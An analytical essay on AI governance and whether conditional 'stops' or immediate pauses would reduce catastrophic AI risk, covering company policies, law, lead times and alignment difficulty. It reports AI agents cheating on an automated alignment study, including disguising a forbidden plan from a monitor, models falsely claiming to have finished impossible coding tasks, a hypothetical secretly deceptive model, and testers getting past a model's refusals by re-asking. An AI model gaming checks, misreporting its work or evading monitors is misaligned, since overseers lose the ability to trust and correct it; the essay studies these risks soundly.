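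The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, contains the nearest thing in force to a conditional stop. Signatories agree to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must first take measures to make them acceptable, such as keeping the model off the market or recalling it. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

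However, each company defines for itself what counts as acceptable and makes the first judgement of whether its model qualifies. The Commission can challenge that judgement, but it has held its powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how readily it will use them against a large American company. Meta refused to sign the Code when it appeared in 2025, so it has not made this promise, though the Act still applies to it.

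The law's coverage of internal work is also limited, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The Code covers the development of models that a company intends to sell in Europe, but an internal research model like the main one behind the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside both the law and the Code until the company plans to sell it or put it into service. For the same reason, Europe has little power over a developer that sells nothing there.

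The US federal government has relied on persuasion. Amodei argued in June that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make tests for the most serious risks mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Instead, in September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its main value may be that rivals made the same promises on the same day, so each has slightly less reason to fear that the others will skip the audit.

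### Set against the assumed regime

The table compares these arrangements with the six features.

| | Developer can't loosen the rules alone | Outside checking | Duty to stop | Penalties | All serious rivals | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No | In some cases, by reviewers it selects | Only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are safe | None | No | Partly |
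| OpenAI's policy | No | By invitation | Its leaders decide | None | No | Yes |
| State laws | No, but must publish changes | Not in California; in Illinois from 2028 | None in California or New York | Up to $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York | Large developers within the state's reach | Mostly reporting |
| EU Act and Code | Partly | Yes, with exceptions | Under the Code, by its own criteria; Commission can order withdrawal | Up to 3% of turnover | Those that sell in Europe | Only for models meant for the market |
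| White House accord | No | Yes, if the company keeps its word | None enforceable | None | Six American companies | Internal controls |

The parts of the regime that produce information exist, at least for the largest Western developers. Companies publish thresholds, test against them and report some incidents, and outside evaluators have seen more in 2026 than before. This should raise d somewhat. But much of the access still depends on the company's consent. METR reviewed Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

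Today's laws and company policies lack most of what would be needed to make developers stop and to keep them stopped. No authority sets the thresholds for stopping. European regulators can take a model off the market but can't easily halt the training of one that a company keeps for internal use. No American law in force lets a regulator even take a model off the market. No common rule binds developers in China and the United States.

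Today's arrangements have roughly half the features of the regime the estimates assume, but that doesn't mean they provide half the benefit. Suppose four companies could each build a system that would cause a catastrophe without proper protection, and each would stop voluntarily 80% of the time. If they decide independently, all four stop in only 41% of cases. Risk then falls by at most a factor of 1.7, even if warnings are perfect and every stop lasts long enough. A tenfold cut would require each company to stop more than 97% of the time. In reality, the companies' decisions affect one another. A frightening incident might make all four stop together, but under a rule like Anthropic's current one, if one company refuses to stop, the others are allowed to continue.

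Christiano's factor of 10 and Greenblatt's factor of 7 are estimates of what might happen if stopping were close to certain, and the voluntary pauses of 2026 don't show anything like that level of certainty. Someone can accept either figure and still think that current laws and policies remove only a small part of the risk.

Amodei's November proposal would supply much of what is missing. He wants a law that requires risk assessments before training or internal use, testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside the companies, and that limits how fast AI may improve itself. Regulators could block internal training as well as commercial releases if they judged the risk unacceptable.

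How much such a law would achieve depends on when the regulator may use that power. Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law, while apparently setting an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. An agency that had to prove a catastrophe was likely before acting could do little with the inconclusive test results that led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their own safeguards in 2025 and 2026.

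## How long could a stop last, and how much safety would it buy?

A company that stops alone has a few months before a rival catches up. A stop that binds every serious developer could last for years if governments keep enforcing it. How much either would reduce risk depends most on alignment difficulty, meaning how much work it takes to make very capable AI systems reliably act as intended. Christiano and Lifland disagreed about this in the comments under *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. Christiano wrote that he would strongly disagree with anyone who claimed that a pause of many years and a thousandfold increase in safety effort couldn't reduce the risk by much. Lifland replied that this seemed to be "our biggest crux".

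In the formula d × h × s, the length of a stop mostly affects h (whether the response holds), and alignment difficulty mostly affects s (whether the response is enough).

### How far ahead are the leading companies?

Lead time limits how long one company or country can wait before rivals catch up. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so this gap is also a rough measure of how far publicly known Chinese AI trails American AI.

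A four-month lag means that open models are now where closed ones were four months ago. How long an American company could stop depends on how long its followers would take to catch up, which may be different. On Epoch's index, the Chinese company Moonshot went from 148.2 with its January model to 151.6 with its April model, a gain of 3.4 points in twelve weeks. At that pace, it would need about six and a half months to close an 8-point gap. The scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests a lead closer to half a year.

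The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's average, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

The figures are similar for hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks that each test one skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight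 models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

This lag limits how long a stop can help if only the leaders observe it. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model will have similar abilities by about March or April 2027, and nobody will be able to withdraw it. Its safeguards may not help much. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

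The deadline could come later. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's newest model well behind the American leaders at hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2. It suggests that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may explain the gap. A company that has kept up partly by copying would probably slow down if the leaders stopped producing new models to copy from.

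All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. They leave out any secret government project and the unreleased models that American companies use internally, so the real lead could be shorter or longer.

A careful company also can't use up its whole lead on a stop. If it restarts level with its rivals, it will be under pressure to skip the slower, safer steps it has just worked out. With a six-month lead, it might stop for four months and keep a two-month lead. Four months is enough time to fix security or build better filters, and if the risk is hacking, it also gives defenders time to repair their software, but it is very little time to solve a scientific problem.

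### Could an international stop hold for years?

Christiano's estimate of a tenfold reduction in risk assumed a regime that covered followers as well as leaders, with export controls on stragglers. Lifland accepted this but still expected any stop, conditional or unconditional, to be hard to enforce for long.

Export controls deny a country the chips it needs to train the most capable models. They weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose training Heron takes 100,000 chips today and better methods cut that number by two thirds every year. Someone could then train it with about 400 chips after five years and with two after ten. Two chips fit in a desktop computer, which is much harder for inspectors to find than a building that holds 100,000.

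Progress during a stop would probably be slower than this, because companies that had stopped would no longer run the large experiments that many improvements come from. A regime could also restrict research on training methods, but it would then have to police what researchers do and publish, which is much harder to check than a shipment of chips.

A stop could also collapse for political reasons in any year. An election could bring in a government that dislikes the agreement, or one country could decide that another is cheating. The table shows how even a modest yearly risk adds up if it stays constant.

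| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting five years | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance of holding off for many years if nobody could solve the problem, provided that people by then understood the risk well. He expected research during the stop to provide that understanding, so that governments would have better reasons to continue in the fifth year than in the first. If "many years" means ten, a 50% chance requires the yearly risk of the stop collapsing to stay below about 7%.

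That is plausible for as long as researchers keep producing striking evidence. But a stop that works also prevents the incidents that frighten people. After five years without such incidents, a finance minister might see only the cost of the stop, especially if scientists had begun to disagree about whether the problem was solved. One advocate of a long international slowdown has said that such a regime often broke down in war games, and strongly favours measures to make leaving harder.

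Few people who favour a negotiated slowdown expect it to last for generations. The *AI 2040* proposal, for example, would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, one of its authors told Axios (*First look*, 2026). So the disagreement about duration is mostly between a few years and about ten, and how much that difference matters depends on what researchers could do with the extra time.

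### How hard is alignment?

Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, so we can only assign probabilities to a range of amounts. Lifland twice asked readers of the exchange whether anyone had studied this distribution. The example below uses invented numbers to show why the distribution matters so much.

Suppose that without a regime, the world would put 1,000 researcher-years into making its first very dangerous AI systems safe. If that is enough, there is no catastrophe for the regime to prevent. So a catastrophe would happen only if the problem takes more than 1,000 researcher-years to solve, perhaps 2,000, a million, or far more. Because the uncertainty is so wide, it makes sense to measure the work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

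Nora thinks alignment needs between 1 and 1,000 times the default effort, and she gives each of those three orders of magnitude the same probability. Omar spreads his probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude, from 1 to 10 billion times the default effort. They agree that a regime would raise the effort a thousandfold. That would be enough to solve alignment across Nora's whole range but only three of Omar's ten orders of magnitude, so she expects the regime to prevent every catastrophe in which the stop holds, and he expects it to prevent 30% of them.

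Nora and Omar may also both think that in some worlds no amount of effort on the current approach would be enough, for instance because today's training methods can't produce a very capable system that anyone can trust. If the chance of this is p and the rest of the probability is spread as before, a thousandfold increase solves 1 − p of Nora's cases and 0.3 × (1 − p) of Omar's. The table shows the results and the largest reduction factor each would allow if people recognised every danger in time and every stop held.

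| Chance that no amount of effort works | Nora: cases solved | Nora: largest factor | Omar: cases solved | Omar: largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no limit | 30% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 27% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 80% | 5 | 24% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 15% | 1.2 |

The hopeless cases almost entirely determine Nora's answer but barely affect Omar's. Christiano sounds more like Nora. But he was sympathetic to the idea that more than 10% of the risk comes from worlds that need a qualitatively different approach, and at 10% Nora's factor is already down to 10. His estimate therefore holds only if some of those worlds also turn out well, perhaps because strict rules push developers towards the different approach.

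Lifland first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove about 5% of the risk, which is hard to reconcile with this kind of model. If no cases were hopeless, he would have to spread the difficulty over 60 orders of magnitude, which doesn't correspond to any amount of work that anyone could do. With a range like Omar's, he would have to treat five in six cases as hopeless. His revised figure of about 20% is easier to explain because it fits a range of ten orders of magnitude in which a third of the cases are hopeless. It also agrees with his overall factor of 1.25.

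At the far end of Omar's range, alignment would need 10 trillion researcher-years, or everyone now alive working on it for more than 1,200 years. Human researchers will never do that much work, so many of the cases he calls "solvable" are hopeless in practice unless AI systems do most of the research.

The even spread is assumed for convenience, and a different distribution can change the answer a great deal. The default effort might fall only slightly short in many of the cases where it fails. Suppose half of Omar's cases need no more than ten times the default effort, and he spreads the other half evenly over the remaining nine orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase then solves 61% of his cases, about twice as many as under the even spread, and the first tenfold increase alone solves 50%. A pessimist would reply that extra effort makes little progress on some scientific problems until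 somebody has the right idea, and that nobody can say whether alignment is one of them.

Even when the research fails, a stop can prevent a catastrophe by continuing. In Omar's original range, with no hopeless cases, researchers fail in 70 of his 100 would-be catastrophes. If Christiano's even chance of holding off applied to those 70, and holding off always worked in the end, the regime would prevent another 35, raising the total from 30 to 65 and the reduction factor from 1.4 to 2.9. Nora gains nothing from this because her researchers never fail. Someone pessimistic about alignment therefore has more reason than an optimist to care whether a stop can last. But holding off only delays the problem unless something else changes in the meantime. Some supporters of long stops hope for ways to make people more intelligent.

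### Where would a thousandfold increase come from?

Time provides only a small part of it. Suppose developers would by default do one year of serious safety work before building the dangerous systems. The table shows how much several kinds of stop would add, using Nora's three orders of magnitude and Omar's ten.

| The stop | Effort compared with the default | Nora: cases solved | Omar: cases solved |
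|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, same workforce | 3 times | 16% | 5% |
| Ten years, same workforce | 10 times | 33% | 10% |
| Ten years, ten times the workforce | 100 times | 67% | 20% |
| Three years, ten times the workforce, with AI multiplying its output tenfold | 300 times | 83% | 25% |
| Ten years, ten times the workforce, with AI multiplying its output tenfold | 1,000 times | 100% | 30% |

On its own, a stop of a few years does little for either of them. In this table, even Nora expects such a stop to solve only one case in six, so Lifland could doubt that it would help much and still be quite optimistic about alignment. Christiano was imagining a world that would also put enormous resources into the problem, with AI systems adding several more orders of magnitude.

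A ban on AI training would not by itself add any safety researchers. Companies pay for much of today's safety research, and a long stop would eventually cut into the revenue that funds it. To get close to the last row, governments would have to pay for the work or require companies to do it, and most of the new researchers would need years of training. Anyone who uses the tenfold estimate is assuming that this happens.

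Once the effort is that large, the length of the stop seems to matter less. In the table, cutting a fully staffed stop from ten years to three reduces the safety benefit by 17 percentage points for Nora and 5 for Omar. If the table captured everything relevant, Christiano and Lifland could agree on how long a stop would last and still disagree almost as much as before.

But the table counts a year's work by ten people as equal to ten years' work by one, which is often wrong for research. If each important experiment takes six months and depends on the result of the last, three years allow six rounds and ten years allow twenty, regardless of how many people work on them. The more alignment research depends on such sequences, the less a short stop would achieve and the less adding staff would help.

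### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, tied his estimates directly to how much time political will could buy. He described five situations:

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives ten years for heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly.
- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for focused safety work.
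- In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands further work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps crudely.
- In Plan D, the company's leaders give little support, and a small internal team has to make do with a limited share of the computing power.
- In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the main task is to increase political will.

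He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. An international scaling-policy regime would be closest to Plan A, and a strong American regulator would be closest to Plan B. The leads that Epoch and AISI measured in 2026 fall within the range for Plan C, so Plan C is roughly the most a willing company could manage alone.

Going from 75% to 7% reduces the risk by a factor of almost 11, close to Christiano's 10. If policy alone caused that fall, Greenblatt would have to believe that ten well-used years would prevent about nine tenths of the takeovers that happen when nobody tries to stop them. His view would then be closer to Nora's than to Omar's.

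Policy probably doesn't cause all of the difference in risk between Plan E and Plan A. Plan E describes a world that makes almost no effort, and by late 2026 companies were already doing more than that. The fair comparison is between Plan A and the mix of plans the world would otherwise follow. If that mix carried a 40% risk (an invented figure), Plan A would cut the risk by a factor of 5.7, to about 7%.

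The plans also differ in more than the time they allow. Governments that can cooperate for ten years are probably competent in other ways, and their companies probably have better security and more cautious leaders. A company with a nine-month lead may owe it to unusually good researchers, who would also do better safety work in any given month. These differences make the time look more valuable than it is, much as evidential updates inflated Greenblatt's sevenfold cut in 2023. There could also be a bias in the other direction. If governments cooperate only after a frightening failure, alignment may be harder than average in the worlds that reach Plan A, and the raw difference between the plans would then understate the benefit of the ten years.

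In 2023, Greenblatt put the risk at 3% under an international pause of ten years or more. That figure isn't strictly comparable with his 7% for Plan A, because it was for "doom" and assumed a halt to all AI-related progress, while Plan A lets AI continue to improve. Still, 7% is high for what he considered the most favourable of his five situations, and it is seven times the 1% that Christiano's remarks imply for extinction.

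Although risk is low under Plan A, the post favours putting most effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. That makes sense if Plan A would remain unlikely however hard people campaigned for it.

### Can AI systems do the safety research?

Christiano and Lifland both put a lot of weight on automating alignment, and Lifland wrote that much of his hope came from it. In 2023 neither had much evidence to go on.

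In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known kinds of model misbehavior, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and another program scored the result. The agents shared what they had learned and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

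The agents could not simply copy a stronger model's answers, and the scoring program disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own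 direction.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while the researchers cost $150 an hour. For the price of one human hour, a laboratory could buy about 37 agent hours, or slightly more than one and a half orders of magnitude. If agent hours were as useful as human ones, that would be a substantial step toward the several orders of magnitude that Christiano had in mind.

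A smaller experiment came closer to the case that matters, where an AI system helps to align its successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released version, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that same audit, and the early version had already had some alignment-relevant training. The two models are also only 2 points apart on Epoch's index, so the result shows that a model can help to train a near equal, which is much easier than controlling a system far beyond it.

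The agents were fast because they could measure success within the hour. At half an hour per attempt, one chip can test 336 methods a week. Chen and colleagues note that more serious failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days. If each attempt took a week, the same chip would test only one method in that time, and this slowdown would outweigh the gain from the agents' low cost. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. A stop would help by holding capability roughly still while alignment work catches up.

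Some failures have no test, either because nobody has seen them yet or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Without a test, an agent has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a separate system to predict new failures from the history of earlier models, but that remains a proposal.

Monitors also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, while a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt. They add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so we can infer little from the low rate about a more capable agent that was trying.

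### Safety research can be convincing and wrong

More research helps only if people can tell when it has succeeded. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, at the British institute that measured the lag in hacking, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents could produce a persuasive case that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

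Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can directly measure whether a very capable system is aligned. Testers can't give it a real chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal workings, and then judge what these imply about the system itself. People make that judgement badly, and an agent that has learned from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes no human would think to look for, and they may produce so much research that nobody has time to check it.

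AI models already give false reports of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These errors are mostly easy to catch because a program either works or doesn't, but there is no such check for an argument about how a future system will behave.

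Combining evidence from several studies is also difficult because they may share the same mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron's successor is secretly pursuing its own aims, and AI agents carry out ten studies to find out. Each study always clears an honest model, and clears a deceptive one half the time. All ten clear the successor. If the studies are independent, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 1 in 4,000. But if all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, they all give the same result, and the chance is still 11%. The regulator sees the same ten reports in both cases. Automated research may make this problem worse, because copies of one AI model are likely to share assumptions.

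In most sciences, later results eventually expose such errors. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because the result that exposes the error could be the catastrophe. This also weakens the comparison with other industries from the 2023 exchange. One participant cited a figure that the Netherlands has about a seventeenth of the American rate of fatal workplace accidents, as a sign that regulation might have very large effects, without claiming to know what caused the difference. Workplace inspectors can learn from thousands of accidents, while a regulator of very capable AI may have to get the rules right before the first accident happens.

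Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways the problem might be solved. For example, researchers could give agents finished research projects with the results withheld and check whether they reach the right conclusions, or one team could hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them. But they also point out that, for now, researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models weaker than humans, whose mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. Chen and colleagues' successes were all with such models.

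Under a scaling policy, false confidence is worse than a known failure, because the regulator lets development resume if researchers wrongly believe they have succeeded, whereas the stop can continue if they know they have failed. In Omar's original example, research solved the problem in 30 of 100 cases, and an even chance of holding off saved 35 of the other 70, for a total of 65. Suppose that in 30% of those 70 cases, or 21, people wrongly conclude that the problem is solved and restart development. An even chance of holding off then saves only about 25 of the remaining 49. The total falls to about 55, and the reduction factor falls from 2.9 to 2.2.

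A regulator could lower that risk by asking, before any restart, which evidence would fail together if one assumption were wrong. It could also require some of the evidence to come from researchers who used different methods and another company's models. Both steps would take time, and the agreement might collapse during any extra year they add.

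## Is it better to wait for dangerous capabilities before stopping?

An immediate pause that covered every country and lasted long enough would probably reduce risk more than waiting for a model to cross a capability threshold. Even the best-known defenders of waiting accept this. Christiano thought that a world united on preventing catastrophe could cut risk significantly further with a long, enforced global pause that also restricted some computing hardware. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that "if it were all up to me, the world would pause now". In 2023, Greenblatt estimated the risk at 3% under a long international pause and 5% under a good regulator.

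Christiano and Karnofsky backed the conditional stop because they doubted the world would agree to such a pause. Most of the argument is therefore about whether an early pause with gaps is better than a later one with more support.

### What stopping early gains and loses

A conditional stop fails if people miss the danger or recognise it too late. An unconditional pause doesn't depend on any test, so d is 1 in the formula d × h × s. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that nobody could easily rule out catastrophic risk from a model only modestly larger than the best then available. He also pointed out that if someone stole and spread a model's weights, later improvements could make it more dangerous, so each slightly bigger model added to the risk even if it passed its tests.

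The main drawback of stopping early is that it limits what researchers can study. If development stops well before models can deceive people over weeks of work, nobody can examine a model that does so. Supporters of waiting also expect a later pause to last longer, because more people will have seen evidence of the danger by then.

Karnofsky thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023, which weakens the case for waiting just to have something worth studying. Kokotajlo has a different reason for letting AI advance further before a long stop. He told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, as able as people and thinking a hundred times faster, might do it in a few years. Stopping now would mean giving up that help. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research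 Institute, doubts that the help would be worth having. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes him arguing that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers.

The table uses invented numbers to compare four stops. It gives the conditional stops a slightly higher s, on the assumption that research on more capable models is more useful.

| The stop | d | h | s | Removed share |
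|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now, worldwide and durable | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 63% |
| Pause now, in some countries and easily reversed | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21% |
| Conditional stop, danger usually recognised | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Conditional stop, danger often missed | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 28% |

On these numbers, the durable global pause is the safest, but a weak early pause does worse than a conditional stop with poor tests. The table includes only the catastrophes each stop prevents, and a weak pause might also cause some.

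### Could a partial pause make things worse?

Christiano worried that chip factories would keep working during a pause confined to large training runs in the West. Suppose Heron's makers have a model at 90 units of effective compute when the pause begins, and the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. After four years there are 16 times as many chips. If the pause then collapses, a developer could train a model at 1,440 units in a single step, more than twice the 600 units at which Heron becomes dangerous. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level more gradually, and a test at 360 units would have set off the alarm.

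The pause has still caused some delay, since without it somebody would have reached 600 units in less than three years. If the pause collapsed, though, people would lose the slow approach to that level, with its chances to notice problems in models that can't yet do much harm. A government that ended the pause deliberately could keep those chances by requiring a test after every fourfold increase.

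The size of the jump also depends on how much the pause slows chip production. The commenter who challenged Christiano expected it to do so. If the stock grew by 40% a year instead of doubling, it would multiply by 3.8 in four years, and the same developer would reach about 350 units, well below the 600 at which Heron becomes dangerous. The strength of the catch-up argument therefore depends on how much chip investment would fall, which neither side estimated.

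Training methods could improve during the pause as well. Karnofsky warned that if a ban covered only large training runs, its end might bring "extraordinarily fast progress" and a fiercer international race. He thought the pause could end without anyone repealing it, because developers might find a way of scaling that the law didn't cover, or win approval for safeguards that looked good but weren't enough. People might also conclude that the advocates of a pause had raised a false alarm.

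Fast catch-up matters less to someone who is very pessimistic. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) makes this point about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. If an explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster barely adds to the risk. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, stockpiling chips during a failed pause could make the outcome much worse.

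The other objection to a partial pause is that researchers and companies would move to countries with laxer rules. Kokotajlo gives some reason to expect less of this than Christiano feared. He argues that Chinese developers make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. His argument would be weaker if much of the American workforce moved abroad and took its methods along.

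Karnofsky considered two pauses that would not restrict chips or training methods. He thought an American law against training anything larger than the best current models would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no sign of international agreement. He expected the law to show other countries how seriously America took the threat, and hoped enforcement would improve. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had "very low confidence" in the first judgement and called the second a guess. Still, they suggest that whether a partial pause helps depends less on what it restricts than on whether it will last and grow.

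### Who has to prove what?

Supporters of an immediate pause also object to the idea of stopping "until" safeguards are ready. They argue that "until" implies the safeguards will eventually be ready, and that a company that pauses on those terms faces the same commercial pressure to resume as it faced to continue. They would rather the company stop until it has shown outsiders that going ahead is safe, which they say may never happen.

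The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Suppose 100 models come up for review, and 10 of them would cause a catastrophe. Tests identify 6 of those 10 as dangerous, are inconclusive for 3, and wrongly identify 1 as safe. Of the 90 safe models, the tests identify 60 as safe and are inconclusive for 30.

| Rule | Dangerous models that go ahead | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
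| Stop only on clear evidence of danger | 4 | 0 |
| Proceed only on clear evidence of safety | 1 | 30 |
| Stop everything | 0 | 90 |

Moving the burden of proof to the developer raises the reduction factor from 2.5 to 10 without any improvement in the tests. But somebody has to be willing to hold back 30 safe models.

Christiano made roughly this point to the commenter who raised unknown dangers, saying that nobody could move the burden of proof "by fiat". A legislature can write the stricter rule, but someone must first persuade it that the unclear cases are dangerous enough to justify it. Unknown dangers are especially hard to use as an argument for the rule, because a developer can't test for something that nobody has described. A strictly applied duty to rule them out would amount to a permanent ban.

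Who has the burden of proof is a separate question from when to stop. A regulator could allow development below a threshold and demand proof of safety above it, as Greenblatt's imagined agency would. If lawmakers set that threshold at the level of today's best models, the conditional stop would begin immediately and be nearly the same in practice as an unconditional pause.

Karnofsky's ideal pause would cover work on making AI more capable in general, the chips most useful for large training runs, and new training methods. It would end once people could see how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and begin again before they had gone too far. He found it plausible that AI development should alternate between pauses and small steps for decades. A strict scaling policy with closely spaced thresholds would look much the same from inside a company, except that the first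 stop would come when a threshold was reached rather than now.

### When will anyone agree to stop?

A conditional stop is easier to agree on because nobody has to give up anything yet. But a company then has to make the whole sacrifice at once, when it has a dangerous and extremely valuable model and knows that its rivals are close behind.

Anthropic's history is some evidence for this objection. The company dropped its promise to pause, and nine months later it announced that it had met its threshold for AI research.

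Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 role-playing exercises, most of which begin a few months before AI systems can take over AI research. Players usually race. In one game, the AI systems at several companies openly warned that they might not be able to align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster. The results deserve little weight on their own, because the group already expected a race and players risk nothing by being reckless. But they illustrate how companies could receive a clear warning and still not stop.

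An early pause would avoid that moment, but governments would have to adopt it before most people were frightened. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller cited surveys suggesting that many people would support a strongly enforced global pause. He also thought that moral stigma could shut down the industry with less need for formal rules. Greenblatt replied that people might support a pause in scaling but probably not one that included hardware. He estimated that a halt to chip production strong enough to last more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia, with huge job losses and a large fall in the stock market. He said he might be overestimating how much hardware such a ban would need to cover.

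Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour thought people in AI safety were part of the political obstacle. *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023) claimed that many of these people privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly endorsed scaling policies because they considered a stop infeasible. As a result, it argued, politicians heard that most experts saw an acceptable way to continue. Leahy and Alfour called this lying for personal gain and accused Christiano of the "loudest silence", since companies were using his idea to make further scaling look safe.

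One commenter answered that backing a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. By that standard, Karnofsky's post was not dishonest, because he stated his first choice plainly.

Karnofsky's disclosed ties, through his wife, to Anthropic and OpenAI still matter. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, found the first half of the post very close to his own views and wondered how far those ties explained why Karnofsky ended up favouring scaling policies over a pause. That preference rests largely on Karnofsky's sense of what is politically possible, which readers can't check the way they can check most of his reasoning.

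A difference in the chance of adoption can easily outweigh a difference in safety. In the first table, the durable global pause removes 63% of the risk and the better conditional stop removes 50%. If the pause has a 5% chance of adoption and the conditional stop has 20%, they remove about 3% and 10% in expectation. The conditional stop removes more risk in expectation whenever it is more than about 1.25 times as likely to be adopted as the pause. If d falls to 0.5, it has to be more than twice as likely.

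### A plan that uses both kinds of stop

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* starts with an unconditional slowdown and later adds a conditional stop. Greenblatt and Lifland are two of its six authors, although they appeared to disagree about scaling policies in 2023. The group calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the next president makes a deal with China in 2029. The main steps are these:

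- Both countries declare their AI chips, move them to licensed data centres and inspect each other's sites. New training stops while they set this up.
- Training resumes in the early 2030s under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time.
- In the mid-2030s they pause at AI systems about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.
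- Superintelligence arrives in 2040, where the same scenario without a deal would have had it in 2030. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

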